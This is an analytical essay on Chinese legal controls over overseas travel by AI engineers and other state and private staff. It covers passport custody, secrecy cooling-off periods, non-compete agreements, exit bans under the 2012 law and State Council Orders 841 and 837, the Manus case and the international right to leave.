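Employers once controlled travel abroad for almost everyone. Under the 1994 rules on citizens' exit and entry (公民出境入境管理法实施细则), anyone living in China who wanted to go abroad for private reasons had to submit their work unit's opinion. The authorities later relaxed this requirement, and by the end of 2003 residents of 101 cities could apply for a passport with only an identity card and household registration booklet, according to Xinhua's *China simplifies passport applications in 2003* (2004).

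State employees remained under tighter control. Shanghai Jiao Tong University School of Medicine's 2019 rules on registration and passport custody cite 2003 interim provisions on private travel by state employees. They also cite a 2015 notice from the Ministry of Public Security and the Communist Party's Central Organisation Department, which manages officials' careers. The notice launched a campaign against improperly obtained or held travel documents. Zhejiang Normal University's 2026 rules on private travel are based partly on a 2014 Organisation Department notice about senior officials.

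These Party and ministry documents rank below laws passed by the legislature. The Passport Law does not expressly allow employers to keep employees' passports, and Article 2 forbids any organisation or individual to hold a passport illegally. Article 15 allows courts, prosecutors, the police, state security organs and administrative supervision bodies to seize the passports of people involved in cases they are handling, but it does not list university personnel offices.

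The statutory basis for passport custody looks weak, even for state employees. Supporters could argue that custody is lawful because employees hand over their passports under official personnel rules, and the law forbids only illegal holding. They could also cite Article 6, which requires state employees to submit extra documents under "relevant provisions of the state" when they apply for a passport, but it does not mention who keeps the passport afterwards. In practice, someone who challenged custody would be challenging Party policy as well as their employer, and would probably lose.

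### From officials to teachers

Passport custody now covers many state employees who have no access to secrets. Universities' own rules are the best evidence because they show directly which employees each university covers.

In June 2026, Zhejiang Wanli University issued new rules on private travel abroad by registered staff (登记备案人员因私出国（境）管理规定). Its Party organisation department holds the passports of managers, secret-related staff, people in a cooling-off period, people in government talent programmes, and everyone with a professional title at associate-professor level or above. Staff must hand over a new passport within ten days. They may not use private trips for academic exchange, research cooperation or international conferences. If someone leaves the country without permission, the university says it will notify disciplinary bodies, the police and the state security organs.

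An AI professor there would have to hand over their passport because of their rank, even if all their research was public. Zhejiang University of Finance and Economics uses similar categories in its passport custody rules (因私护照集中保管的暂行规定) and can add anyone else it considers necessary. The Shanghai medical school also lets its units decide which other staff to register.

Some universities require ordinary staff to seek approval for travel or file their plans, but do not necessarily hold their passports. Beijing Forestry University's 2023 rules on private travel apply to all serving and retired staff, including those contracted by the university. Its departments also apply the rules to research assistants they hire themselves. Guangzhou University's 2024 notice requires all staff to file their plans online at least five days before a holiday trip, even to a visa-free country. The university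 normally refuses requests to travel for tourism or family visits on working days.

Press reports show a similar spread of travel controls in schools, hospitals and state companies. Sources told Radio Free Asia that schoolteachers in Xiamen and Tai'an had to hand in their passports in 2018 (*China Curbs Teachers' Overseas Travel, Recalls Passports 'Nationwide'*). By July 2024, the authorities were requiring teachers, schoolchildren and bank staff to hand over their passports or ask permission to travel, according to notices posted by social media users and described by Radio Free Asia (*China slaps travel restrictions on teachers, banking sector staff*).

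A Financial Times investigation later that year found the practice in several provinces. According to Firstpost's *Why China is asking school teachers to hand in their passports*, a primary school teacher in Sichuan told the newspaper that all teachers and public-sector employees had been told to hand in their passports and had to apply to the city education bureau to travel. IBTimes UK's *China Demands Teachers Surrender Passports*, which drew on the same investigation, also named Hubei and Anhui. It reported that controls a 2003 national rule had placed on middle and senior officials now covered rank-and-file staff.

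In August 2025, the New York Times reported that the controls had reached some doctors, government contractors and employees of state-owned companies. Some cities made retirees wait two years to get their passports back. Officials' reasons included national security, corruption and costs, but some employees said they had no access to sensitive information or government money (*China tightens leash on foreign travel for govt employees*, carried by Deccan Herald). *China's travel ban on teachers* (Business Today, 2025) quotes a staff message sent to a newly hired literature teacher: "We will currently not permit any overseas vacations".

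The New York Times interviewed only seven public employees, and local practice clearly varies, so these reports cannot show how many people are affected. But together with the university rules, they leave little doubt that a person can lose control of their passport without ever holding a secret-related post.

### Whether a private company can do the same

Private AI companies have reportedly collected passports too, but their legal position is weaker than a university's. Article 9 of the Labour Contract Law forbids employers to hold workers' identity cards or other documents when recruiting them, according to the Chinese text in CECC's *Labor Contract Law of the People's Republic of China* (2007). A passport is plainly such a document. Under Article 84, the labour authorities must order an employer that breaks this rule to return the documents, and must penalise it under other relevant laws.

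A company could argue only weakly that Article 9 applies just at the time of hiring. Article 84 penalises the unlawful holding of documents without limiting the offence to recruitment, and a ban that expired on an employee's first day would protect very little. A claim that staff handed over their passports voluntarily is harder to judge. An employer that keeps a passport safe at the employee's request has not seized it, but the arrangement looks much more like seizure if the employee risks dismissal by refusing or cannot get the passport back on demand. A contract clause allowing the employer to hold passports would not settle the matter, because Article 26 invalidates terms that violate mandatory legal rules.

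Public institutions, unlike private companies, may be able to depart from the labour law. Its Article 96 gives priority to other laws, administrative regulations or State Council provisions on staff whom public institutions employ under the appointment system. It is not obvious that a Party or ministry notice counts as any of these.

A private company with a classified contract has a stronger case for holding employees' passports than one without. It must manage its secret-related staff and apply the exit-approval procedure to them, and it could try to use the same registration and custody system as the surveying academy. But to hold their passports, it would still need authority from outside the secrecy law or an instruction from officials. This justification would not extend to colleagues who work only on a commercial chatbot. None of the State Secrets Law, the Passport Law or the Labour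 Contract Law lets a private employer hold those colleagues' passports against their will.

An engineer in that position could ask the labour authorities to order the passport's return. But the complaint would reveal a wish to travel, and the authorities might be reluctant to act if other officials had encouraged the company to collect passports. Getting a replacement is not simple either, because the Passport Law allows reissue when a passport is lost or stolen, or for other justified reasons, but does not specifically mention one that an employer refuses to return. If the engineer falsely reported the old passport lost, the police could cancel the new one and fine the engineer 2,000 to 5,000 yuan.

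## Restrictions after leaving a secret-related job

An engineer who resigns from a secret-related post remains subject to the travel rules during a cooling-off period. Article 46 of the State Secrets Law requires this period, and the employer they are leaving decides how long it lasts. The requirement applies to people who leave a secret-related post (离岗) as well as those who leave the employer altogether (离职), so an engineer who moves from a military contract to the same company's consumer chatbot also goes through a cooling-off period.

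### The exit procedure

Article 53 of the implementing regulations lists the steps required before the engineer leaves. The employer interviews the engineer to remind them of their duties, and the engineer signs a departure pledge in addition to the one they signed when they took the post. The employer also takes back secret documents and devices, ends the engineer's access to classified systems and sets the length of the cooling-off period. The regulations give the engineer no say in that length and no way to appeal it.

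Staff who skip these steps may find it hard to change jobs. The Ministry of State Security states in its public notice *What Should Secret-Related Personnel Watch For When Changing Jobs?* (涉密人员换工作，要注意点啥？, 2026) that an employer must not transfer a leaver's "organisational relations", which usually means Party membership, or complete similar formalities until the leaver has returned everything. Under Nanchang Hangkong University's 2018 rules, the secrecy office must approve a move to another employer before the personnel office will process it.

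Two of the three cases in the ministry's notice concern documents. Han, who handled confidential papers at a company, passed the civil service exam, arranged the resignation by phone and had someone else complete the paperwork. The company later found two secret-level files missing from Han's safe, and Han was disciplined. Xu, a key employee at a research institute, copied 25 secret-level files to a personal laptop before leaving and two more secret files to a private device after starting the new job. The notice says only that the authorities dealt with Xu "according to law". If the training run were a classified project, an engineer who kept its logs for a foreign verifier would be doing much the same as Xu.

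### What the cooling-off period restricts

The law forbids jobs and travel that breach the rules, but neither the law nor the regulations list the forbidden jobs or specify who should list them. In practice, employers list them, according to legal scholar Xie Decheng (谢德成, 2021) of Northwest University of Political Science and Law in *The Legal Regulation of Secret-Related Employees' Mobility* (涉密型雇员流动的法律规制).

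People who leave a secret-related job can still apply to travel abroad during the restriction period. The law as passed forbids only travel that breaks the rules, and under the Ministry of State Security's notice, they must not go abroad without approval. Approval may be hard to get, though. Nanchang keeps people at their old grade until the period ends, so its near-ban on private trips still applies to them. *How is China changing its state secrets law*, a South China Morning Post explainer on the draft revision, described the rule more strictly, as a ban on overseas travel for the whole period.

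Article 53 does not specify who makes decisions or supervises the engineer after they leave. Xie describes an arrangement he attributes to the national secrecy administration. Leavers tell their old employer where they are going, and the employer asks the city-level secrecy administration where the leaver's social insurance is registered to take over. That office manages the restriction period with the local labour authorities and the police where the person lives and has their household registration. If the arrangement works as described, the engineer cannot escape supervision by moving to another city.

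Xie wrote in 2021 that employees who resign for a new job seldom keep their departure pledges once they have started it. The travel restriction is probably easier to enforce than the job restriction, because an employer may already hold the person's passport and the exit-entry police may have their name on a register. In the third case in the ministry's notice, Lu had left the armed forces and signed a contract to work abroad, knowing that the cooling-off period had not ended. The plan fell through, but the notice gives no details of how the authorities found out or what they did to stop it.

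Once the period ends, the secrecy rules no longer restrict where the engineer can work, but the engineer must still keep the secrets. Article 53 also forbids using those secrets to provide services to any organisation or person, or for gain, and it sets no end date. Using them in paid advice to a foreign verifier would break that rule even many years later.

### How long it lasts

The law and the regulations do not set how long the restrictions last. Xie reports the national secrecy administration's requirements as two to three years for core personnel, one to two years for important personnel and six months for general personnel. Xie cites no document for these figures, and they predate the 2024 regulations, so they are best treated as a guide to what employers were doing around 2021. Nanchang's rules also give no figures. Under them, the length depends on how far the person's work involved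 secrets and on state rules.

The employer chooses the length of the restriction within these ranges, so an important-grade engineer could wait one year or two years after doing the same work, depending on how cautious the company is.

Under the Civil Servant Law, Xie notes, civil servants in posts involving state secrets cannot resign until they have left those posts and served the cooling-off period. Nanchang also applies the period to retirees and to staff on secondment to secret-related posts, and its students on placements at military-industry organisations may have to serve one too. A graduate student who spent a summer on a classified AI project could therefore face restrictions before starting a first job.

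### Leaving without permission

Under Article 54 of the regulations, the employer's duty to report serious breaches also covers people who leave without authorisation (擅自离职). The secrecy administration then takes "measures", which the article does not specify.

It also does not define leaving without authorisation. Under the Labour Contract Law, an employee can normally resign by giving 30 days' written notice, without the employer's consent. An engineer who gave notice but left before attending the interview and returning materials would probably count as having left without authorisation. It is less clear what happens if the engineer does everything required and the employer still refuses to let them go.

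A similar problem arose in a 2018 dispute over a rocket-engine researcher surnamed Zhang. A private company had hired Zhang away from the Xi'an Aerospace Propulsion Institute, reportedly raising Zhang's pay from 120,000 yuan a year to a million. In late September an article about the departure spread widely online. Its title asked whether someone whose resignation could affect China's Moon landing deserved only a place at the bottom of a state-owned enterprise.

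The institute responded that Zhang was an important secret-related employee with a two-year cooling-off period. It said Zhang had left on their own initiative, which put state secrets and the institute's technical secrets at considerable risk. It also asked Xi'an's labour arbitration commission to order Zhang to return, continue the employment contract and serve the cooling-off period at the institute.

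According to Xie, hardly anyone disputed that Zhang had to go through a cooling-off period. The legal disagreement was over where Zhang had to serve it. The institute claimed that staff must serve the period inside the organisation and so cannot resign until it is over. Xie considers this a mistake, which some other state-owned military companies also make. Xie does not report how the arbitration ended.

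The current rules mostly support Xie's reading. Article 53 regulates the jobs people take during the period after leaving their employer, which would make little sense if they all had to stay. For an unauthorised departure, Article 54 provides for a report to the secrecy administration and does not mention sending the person back to work. But "measures" is a broad word, and officials who wanted Zhang back at the institute might have interpreted it to allow that.

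### How a non-compete agreement differs

Many technology workers also face a non-compete agreement when they resign. This contract under labour law stops a former employee from joining a competitor or starting a competing business. The employee owes this duty to the employer, whereas the cooling-off period is a public duty that protects state secrets, and an engineer can be under both at once.

| | Cooling-off period | Non-compete agreement |
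|---|---|---|
| Who it can cover | People leaving secret-related posts | Senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality |
| Who sets the length | The employer | Employer and employee, by agreement |
| Length | Reportedly six months to three years, depending on grade | Two years at most |
| Effect on work | No jobs that breach secrecy rules | No work for competitors |
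| Effect on travel | Approval needed to go abroad | None |
| Payment | Benefits or compensation under state rules, with no amount in the law | Monthly compensation |
| Early release for the employee | No procedure in the law or regulations | Possible if the employer fails to pay for three months |

If a non-compete agreement doesn't specify compensation, an employee who has complied with it can claim 30% of their average monthly wage over the previous year, according to Xie's summary of Supreme People's Court rules. An engineer who earned 60,000 yuan a month would get 18,000 yuan a month. Xie thinks compensation should instead cover the difference in pay between the forbidden job and an ordinary one, which could be very large for a leading AI researcher.

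Of the two restrictions, probably only the non-compete agreement applies to most staff at private AI companies. Employees of private firms mostly handle commercial secrets, and Xie writes that they leave under the same rules as any other worker. Some employers have also tried to impose a "cooling-off period" to protect commercial secrets. Yang Xiaoshi (杨晓石, 2024), in *Discussion on the Release Period of Trade Secret* (商业秘密的脱密期探讨), notes that labour law does not clearly provide for this and that its legality is disputed. Even if such a clause is valid, it probably could not create a duty to get official approval for a trip abroad.

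### The employer as player and referee

Xie's main objection to the system is that it gives employers a conflict of interest. The law makes the employer responsible for protecting secrets, but also lets it decide which employees are secret-related, how long their cooling-off periods last and, in practice, which jobs they may not take. An employer with its own commercial secrets has an incentive to choose the longest period and draw up a long list of forbidden employers. It could also label ordinary business information a state secret and use the cooling-off period to keep staff from joining competitors.

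An employee who objects to a cooling-off period may not know where to challenge it. Setting the period looks like an exercise of government power, which suggests suing an administrative body, but an employer sets it, which suggests labour arbitration. Xie found no clear mechanism for courts to review an employer's decisions on who is secret-related, at what grade and for how long.

Xie also considered the lack of pay unfair. An employee might have a three-year cooling-off period and a two-year non-compete agreement covering the same information. That employee receives compensation for two years and nothing for the third, although the restriction on work continues. A colleague who knows only state secrets receives no compensation. Xie warned that the cooling-off period could become just a slogan, because it is unpaid and disciplinary penalties mean little to someone who has already left.

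Xie proposed moving decisions on grades, cooling-off periods and forbidden jobs to a neutral assessment group for each industry, which employees could sue in the administrative courts. Employers would pay compensation during the cooling-off period. Staff moving between state-owned companies could skip the period if their new post was also secret-related and the old employer's state and commercial secrets did not overlap.

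Other proposals would make leaving harder. Employers could withhold performance pay and personnel files from core staff who failed to hand over secret materials, and could claim damages for any loss. Xie wanted the system to be enforceable as well as fairer, and these measures would leave an engineer hoping to leave with evidence worse off.

The 2024 reforms provided for compensation in principle, but they did not create a neutral body to set the length of the restriction period. Article 53 expressly requires the employer, which has an interest in the outcome, to set it.

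### From resignation to the first trip

Suppose an engineer in an important-grade post gives written notice on 1 March 2027. The 30-day notice period ends on 31 March. During March the company interviews the engineer, collects their secret files and work laptop, closes their accounts and has them sign the pledge. It sets a cooling-off period of two years, the longest that Xie reports for that grade. According to Xie, the period starts when employment ends, so it runs until 31 March 2029.

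The engineer's sister is getting married in Singapore in August 2027. The engineer can apply to go, but if the company follows rules like Nanchang's, it will generally refuse such requests and allow only exceptions. If the engineer gets approval, has a secrecy briefing and gets their passport back, the wedding could be their first lawful trip. If the request is refused, they can't leave without secrecy approval until 1 April 2029, two years after their last day at work. By then, anything they know about a training run would be at least two years old. They would still need their passport, and an exit ban could still stop them.

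If the company set a one-year period instead, the engineer could travel freely from 1 April 2028. A general-grade colleague who left on the same day could do so from 1 October 2027, while a core-grade colleague with a three-year period would have to wait until April 2030.

The two-year period could also end earlier if the engineer had left the classified project before resigning. If they had transferred to the consumer chatbot on 1 October 2026 and the company had started the period then, it would end around 1 October 2028, six months sooner. In either case, the duty to keep the project's secrets would last much longer. A highly secret file dated March 2027 with the maximum default term would stay secret until March 2047.

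## Exit bans and the 2026 rules on technology

Border officers can still turn back an engineer who has served a cooling-off period and has their passport. They need a legal ground, and the main ones are in the Exit and Entry Administration Law, which took effect in July 2013. Order 841 added more grounds in September 2026.

### The six grounds in the 2012 law

Article 12 of the law, in the English text of the National People's Congress' *Order of the President of the People’s Republic of China* (2012), bars Chinese citizens from leaving in six situations:

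1. They have no valid travel documents, or they refuse or evade border inspection.
2. They are still serving a criminal sentence, or are a suspect or defendant in a criminal case.
3. They are involved in an unsettled civil case and a court has decided that they may not leave.
4. They are in a no-exit period after a conviction for a border offence, or after another country sent them home for illegal exit, residence or work.
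5. They may endanger national security or interests, and a competent State Council department has decided that they may not leave.
6. Another law or administrative regulation bars them from leaving.

The fifth ground poses the greatest risk to the engineer. It allows a central department to bar a person from leaving if it decides that the person may endanger national security or interests, even without a charge, conviction or past misconduct. Article 12 does not define "national security" or "national interests" and sets no limit on how long the ban can last. The test resembles the one for exit approval but applies to every citizen. Since 2013, a ministry could have used this ground to stop the trip of any engineer it suspected of planning to meet a foreign verifier.

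Officers appear to have used this ground in June 2026 against the family of Yu Wensheng, a human rights lawyer. Yu's wife and son were trying to cross from Shenzhen into Hong Kong when officers reportedly told them that leaving could "endanger national security", according to *China’s New Border Controls and the End of the Reform-Era Bargain* from Howard's China Explainer. Yu later said that all three were under exit restrictions. Yu and his wife had served prison sentences for inciting subversion. Amnesty International's letter *EU action needed to end China’s exit bans targeting human rights defenders*, which also describes the case, mentions no accusation against their son.

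Before Order 841, written law already allowed exit bans outside criminal investigations. Observers cited by Asia Times said the authorities could stop people only during a criminal investigation and that this gap may have prompted the new rules, but the Yu case makes that explanation doubtful. A ministry may still prefer a ground that names export controls, because it is easier to defend than a general appeal to national interests.

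Article 28 applies to foreign nationals and has no equivalent of the fifth ground. It covers criminal cases, court decisions in civil cases, unpaid wages and any other ground set out in a law or administrative regulation. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese organisation that studies export controls, points out that the article could apply to a foreigner who breaks China's export rules.

### The three new grounds in Order 841

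Premier Li Qiang signed Order 841 on 22 July 2026 and the government published it on 31 July, according to Hamamoto's *China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15* (2026). Many of the order's 19 articles concern travel warnings and visa agencies. Article 4 adds three grounds for barring Chinese citizens from leaving the country. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) prints the article in Chinese and English.

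| Ground | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud, or for illegal exit or entry | Immigration authorities | 6 months to 3 years from the end of the penalty |
| Unlawful or criminal activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | A competent State Council department, or the government of the person's home province after a diplomatic mission or similar body has verified the facts | 6 months to 3 years from the person's return |
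| Breach of export-control, technology import-export or other rules that may endanger industrial or technological security | The Ministry of Commerce or another competent State Council department | None stated |

The first ground could apply to an engineer who tried to get around passport custody by falsely reporting the passport lost and getting a new one. If the police punished this with administrative detention, the immigration authorities could bar the engineer from leaving China for up to three years.

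The second could apply to an engineer who spoke to a foreign verifier abroad and then came home. The activity need only be unlawful, so the authorities do not need a criminal conviction. HRIC (2026), the weekly brief of Human Rights in China, objects that the process involves no court, charge or defence, and that people will learn of the ban only after they have re-entered China. An engineer could avoid the ban by not returning to China.

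The technology ground for an exit ban requires that a citizen has actually broken a rule, in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The harm need only be possible. An engineer who merely knows how to build a model, or who tells a verifier how large a training run was, has probably not broken an export rule, but one who hands over source code may have.

Article 4 does not specify who must establish the breach. The first ground requires a completed penalty, but the technology ground does not, so the Ministry of Commerce could apparently find the breach and impose the ban in the same decision. The phrase "or other rules" could also allow officials to cite rules on data or investment.

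A columnist quoted by Asia Times reads "may endanger" as a sign that the authorities will act before any harm occurs. CISTEC sees a clear basis for exit bans even when nobody has broken a specific rule, such as an export control. The wording of the technology ground does not support this reading, but the fifth ground in the 2012 law already gives ministries that power.

The officials who explained the order seem to have been thinking of future transfers. In a question-and-answer text reposted by Zhitongcaijing (2026), they described people who leave China and then illegally transfer technology. Officials would need either an earlier breach or the 2012 law to stop someone before a first transfer. The technology ground fits better when a company or engineer has already transferred technology and officials want to prevent further transfers.

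The technology ground is potentially the harshest of the three because it has no time limit, while bans on the other two grounds expire within three years. Article 4 does not require the ministry to set an end date or review the ban, so a ban could last until the ministry chooses to lift it. Zhou (2026) points out the missing time limit in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, a note from the law firm DLA Piper.

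It is also unclear how Order 841 fits with Article 12. The legal scholar Cheng Xiezhong told Asia Times that breaking technology-trade rules is one example of endangering national security and interests, which would put the new ground under the fifth item. The new ground could equally be a separate one under the sixth item, which lets regulations add grounds. This could affect a legal challenge, because the engineer could argue under the fifth item that the ministry must show a risk to national security or interests, while a risk to an industry might be enough under the sixth.

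Hamamoto compared the order with the rules in the United States and Japan. Both countries can treat giving controlled technology to certain people inside the country as an export, but Hamamoto found no provision in either country's export controls for stopping anyone who holds the technology from leaving. As of 6 November 2026, Hamamoto had also found no implementing rules for China's technology ground for exit bans and no reported case of its use.

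### Reasons for travel and electronic data

Article 3 of Order 841 requires travellers to have true and lawful reasons for applying to leave or enter China. When officials check a traveller's identity or reasons, they may ask questions and demand relevant documents, materials and electronic data, and the traveller must cooperate.

The article's term "electronic data" is broad enough to include messages and bookings, though the article doesn't mention phone searches or passwords. The only limit in the wording is that the data must be relevant, so an officer who doubts the engineer's reason for a trip could probably ask to see messages about it. The 2012 law already lets border officers inspect travellers' belongings for reasons of national security.

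*In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, a client note by Song and Guan from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, describes the checking of electronic data as one of the order's most substantive changes. Song and Guan expect officials to compare passport use, travel histories and household registration across databases. They are mainly concerned with people who use both Chinese and foreign identities, but officials could also use the same records to find that an engineer's last three "family visits" were to a city where the engineer has no family.

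If a traveller submits false materials or makes a false statement, the immigration authorities can refuse to issue a travel document or to let them leave. In another Han Kun note, Chen Cheng, Duan Zhichao and Xie Shipo (2026) count this as a fourth new ground for an exit ban, while Song and Guan keep it separate from the bans in Article 4. Immigration officials can refuse exit on this ground without waiting for a ministry, so it may be the quickest way to stop someone already at the airport.

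Suppose the engineer is going to a sister's wedding in Singapore and also plans to meet a verifier there. Giving only the wedding as the reason for travel is true but incomplete, and Article 3 does not clearly make that a false statement. If an officer asks about other meetings and the engineer denies having any planned, the denial is a false statement.

Helping with a cover story is also punishable. Chen and colleagues report fines of 5,000 to 10,000 yuan for an individual who issues a false invitation letter, and 10,000 to 50,000 yuan for an organisation. The managers and staff responsible can be fined too.

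### Written reasons and the exception for national security

Under Article 6 of Order 841, the authority that imposes an exit ban must promptly notify the immigration authorities and give the person written notice of the facts, reasons, legal basis and ways to seek redress. This duty covers anyone lawfully barred from leaving, so it seems to apply to bans under the 2012 law as well as bans on the new grounds. Article 12 of the 2012 law contains no such requirement, and neither does the exit-approval rule in the State Secrets Law.

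In the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026), Guo Yongliang, a professor at the China People's Police University, described clearer channels for seeking remedies as one of the order's benefits to travellers. Article 6 does not name the remedies. For an ordinary administrative decision in China, they are usually administrative reconsideration and then a lawsuit.

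The authority can withhold notice where giving it could affect national security, a criminal investigation or "similar matters". Read strictly, this exception depends on the effect of the notice itself. Telling an engineer that the ministry has fined their company for an unlicensed export is unlikely to harm national security, even if the export did. But the authority decides whether the exception applies, and a person who never receives a notice will find it hard to challenge that decision.

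Song and Guan write that the traveller must receive notice before the restriction takes effect. Article 6 requires prompt notice to the immigration authorities but sets no deadline for telling the traveller. Border officers tell the traveller only what the deciding authority's notice contains. An engineer could still learn of a ban at passport control, from an officer who doesn't know the reason or may not give it.

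Exit bans are already common, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a Globe and Mail report republished by ChinaTechNews. The government doesn't publish the bans, but the report cites an analysis by the rights group Safeguard Defenders, which found a tenfold increase in five years and about 136,000 court verdicts imposing bans in 2025. That count leaves out the bans an AI engineer would most likely face, which ministries impose without going to court.

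### An employer's permission and a border ban

Song and Guan distinguish an organisation's own approval and passport-custody procedures from a formal exit ban, which has a different legal basis and procedure. Staff who travel without their organisation's approval, or fail to hand back a passport, have generally committed an internal administrative breach. Border officers can enforce an exit ban only if a competent authority has imposed one and notified the immigration authorities.

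Permission under one system therefore doesn't lift a restriction under the other. Even if the engineer's company approves the Singapore trip and releases the passport, the Ministry of Commerce can still stop the engineer from leaving. The company can also refuse to release the passport after the ministry lifts a ban. The engineer can travel only if neither restriction applies, and may have no way to check in advance whether the ministry has imposed a ban.

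Song and Guan were writing about public officials and people in sensitive posts, but the distinction between an employer's refusal and an official exit ban is probably even clearer for ordinary staff at a private AI company. If an engineer there still has a passport and no authority has imposed a ban, the company's refusal alone gives border police no obvious ground to stop them, though the engineer might lose their job.

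The distinction is less secure for secret-related personnel, because their duty to obtain exit approval comes from the State Secrets Law. Leaving without approval therefore breaks the law as well as the employer's rules. Officers could argue that the sixth ground in Article 12, which covers exits barred by other laws, lets them stop such a person even without a separate decision. They would need to know that the person was secret-related, and could use the registers that some employers send to the police to check.

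Song and Guan state that, under the technology ground, the authorities may not stop people from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. This is a sound reading of Article 4, which requires a breach. But a ministry could still use the fifth ground in the 2012 law, treating an engineer's job as evidence that their departure might endanger national interests.

The same note advises companies to apply graded controls before staff travel, especially for researchers in AI, integrated circuits and quantum technology. It also suggests reviews before key staff join a foreign competitor. Chen and colleagues also recommend adding staff travel to companies' export-control checks. A company that followed this advice would screen engineers largely by occupation, although occupation alone is not grounds for a ban. These company checks may be the order's main effect on many AI staff.

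### Critics and the official reply

Critics of Order 841 mostly object to its vague terms. Amnesty International argues that the order allows travel restrictions based on broad notions of national security and national interests, and lets officials keep their reasons from the people affected. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that officials can define security and criminal activities vaguely and change the definitions easily, and that outsiders will learn how China uses the rules only once there are cases (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

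The Cyberspace Administration of China, which monitors online discussion, replied to public worries a week before the order took effect. It said the measures targeted people involved in illegal cross-border activities, not ordinary citizens with legitimate reasons to travel, according to *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The state-run Global Times had earlier called the rules a refinement of existing ones.

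The agency's reply is probably accurate for most travellers. China recorded more than 697 million entries and exits in 2025, and its officials have neither the means nor an obvious reason to investigate more than a tiny share of them. An AI engineer has less reason to be reassured. The agency did not say who decides whether a reason is legitimate, and Chinese officials would probably not accept a private meeting with a foreign verifier as legitimate.

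The Global Times also has a point about continuity, since the broadest power dates from 2012. The technology ground is narrower than that power, and the duty to give reasons is an improvement on it. The critics' case is stronger on how the provisions work together, because a ministry can impose a technology ban with no end date, withhold its reasons, and leave the engineer to discover the ban at the airport.

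### Sending engineers abroad under Order 837

Order 837, the State Council's regulation on outbound investment, addresses companies that transfer technology by relocating people. Li Qiang signed it on 5 May 2026, according to Sinocism's *Ministry of Justice, NDRC, and MOFCOM Officials Answer Reporters' Questions* (2026), and it took effect on 1 July.

Article 13 forbids investors to transfer prohibited technology, goods, services or related data abroad. It specifically covers transfers by sending technical staff abroad, organising people to work there, giving technical guidance across borders or arranging training overseas. Investors need authorisation to transfer restricted items in any of these ways. Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*, which translates the regulation, interprets it as also covering remote technical support.

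Suppose a Chinese AI company opens a laboratory in Singapore and sends ten engineers to rebuild its recommendation system there. If China's export catalogue restricts that kind of system, the company needs authorisation before the engineers share how it works, even if they carry no files. It is less clear whether the company would need authorisation to send a team to work on a general-purpose language model, because the catalogue does not mention such models.

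The regulation does not ban engineers from travelling or add a new list of controlled technology. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia notes that it relies on existing laws and creates no new export-control approval regime. Freshfields, another law firm, says Article 13 restates existing prohibitions and explicitly extends them to indirect transfers. But the penalties are heavier. According to the law firm Reed Smith, investors and responsible staff can face civil and criminal liability, financial penalties and disqualification.

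Order 837 defines investors as enterprises, other organisations and individuals resident in China. Article 13 would not apply to an engineer on a private trip to meet a verifier, because the engineer is not investing. It could apply to an engineer who put money into a start-up abroad and then went to work there, although officials still have to write the detailed rules for individuals.

Chen and colleagues see Order 841 as a way to enforce Article 13, since the Ministry of Commerce can now stop people from leaving if their travel would transfer controlled technology. CMS, a European law firm, makes a similar point in *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* and expects Chinese companies to become more cautious about technology deals. But Article 13 binds the investor, while an exit ban on technology grounds requires a breach by the citizen. If a company sends an engineer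 abroad without authorisation, the ministry would still have to explain which rule the engineer personally broke.

Article 22 requires people in China who need to give evidence abroad, either in investment disputes or to foreign judicial or law-enforcement investigators, to follow the rules on state secrets, data and technology exports and to get approval where the law requires it. A body that checks compliance with an AI agreement is not obviously a judicial or law-enforcement authority, so an engineer's report to it may fall outside this article, though the secrecy and export rules would still apply.

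### The Manus case

The best-known reported exit ban in the AI industry came before either order took effect. Meta, the American owner of Facebook, had agreed to buy Manus, a Singapore-based AI start-up with Chinese roots. The Indian news agency IANS (2026) put the price at $2 billion. Chinese authorities reviewed the deal.

In March 2026, during the review, China barred Manus's co-founders from leaving the country, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters relayed on 25 March. CISTEC cites the Reuters story but mentions only the chief executive. China blocked the acquisition in April. The Associated Press called the move unexpected and linked it to apparent concern about the transfer of advanced technology.

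CISTEC does not state the legal ground for the March ban. The fifth ground in Article 12 of the 2012 law seems the most likely, since it allows a central department to act on a possible danger to national interests while a review is still under way. Order 841's technology ground might not have suited the case even if it had been in force, because officials would first have needed to identify a breach by the people they wanted to stop from leaving.

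Geopolitechs reports that some observers suspect the Manus dispute helped bring about Order 837, although neither the regulation nor the official explanation mentions the company. Officials had spent more than a year drafting the regulation when the government published it in June, so they began well before the travel ban. The dispute therefore did not prompt the regulation, though it may have sped up the drafting or shaped Article 13.

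The reported ban also suggests that having a foreign headquarters does little to protect a company's staff while they are in China. An engineer employed by a Singapore company could also be barred from leaving after a visit home. However, the Manus founders led a company involved in a major acquisition, and their treatment does not show that officials would impose a ban on an ordinary engineer.

### The right to leave in international law

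Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. A state may restrict this right only by law, only where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights of others, and only in ways consistent with the other rights in the treaty.

The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, explained these conditions in its General Comment 27 of 1999. Restrictions must be proportionate, and states should use the least intrusive measure that would work. Laws should set precise criteria and not give officials unlimited discretion. As an example, the Committee said that a state may not stop people from leaving merely because they hold state secrets.

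By that standard, a rule that bars core secret-related staff from all private travel would almost certainly fail, because it depends on the person's post and not on the risk of a particular trip. The same objection would apply to the cooling-off period where employers refuse travel by default. A ban on one engineer, based on evidence that they were about to sell a classified weapons design, could well pass. A ban meant to stop someone from reporting that the government was breaking a treaty would be harder to justify.

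The general comment's list of unnecessary barriers also includes some of the paperwork that Chinese employers require, such as supporting statements from employers and an exact description of the travel route.

China signed the Covenant in October 1998 but has not ratified it, so Article 12 is not a binding treaty obligation on the mainland. Under the law of treaties, a signatory must avoid acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. That duty is too general to protect an engineer stopped at an airport. The engineer also cannot complain to the Committee, because China has not accepted its procedure for individual cases. The Committee's general comments are influential interpretations of the Covenant, but they do not bind even states that have ratified it.

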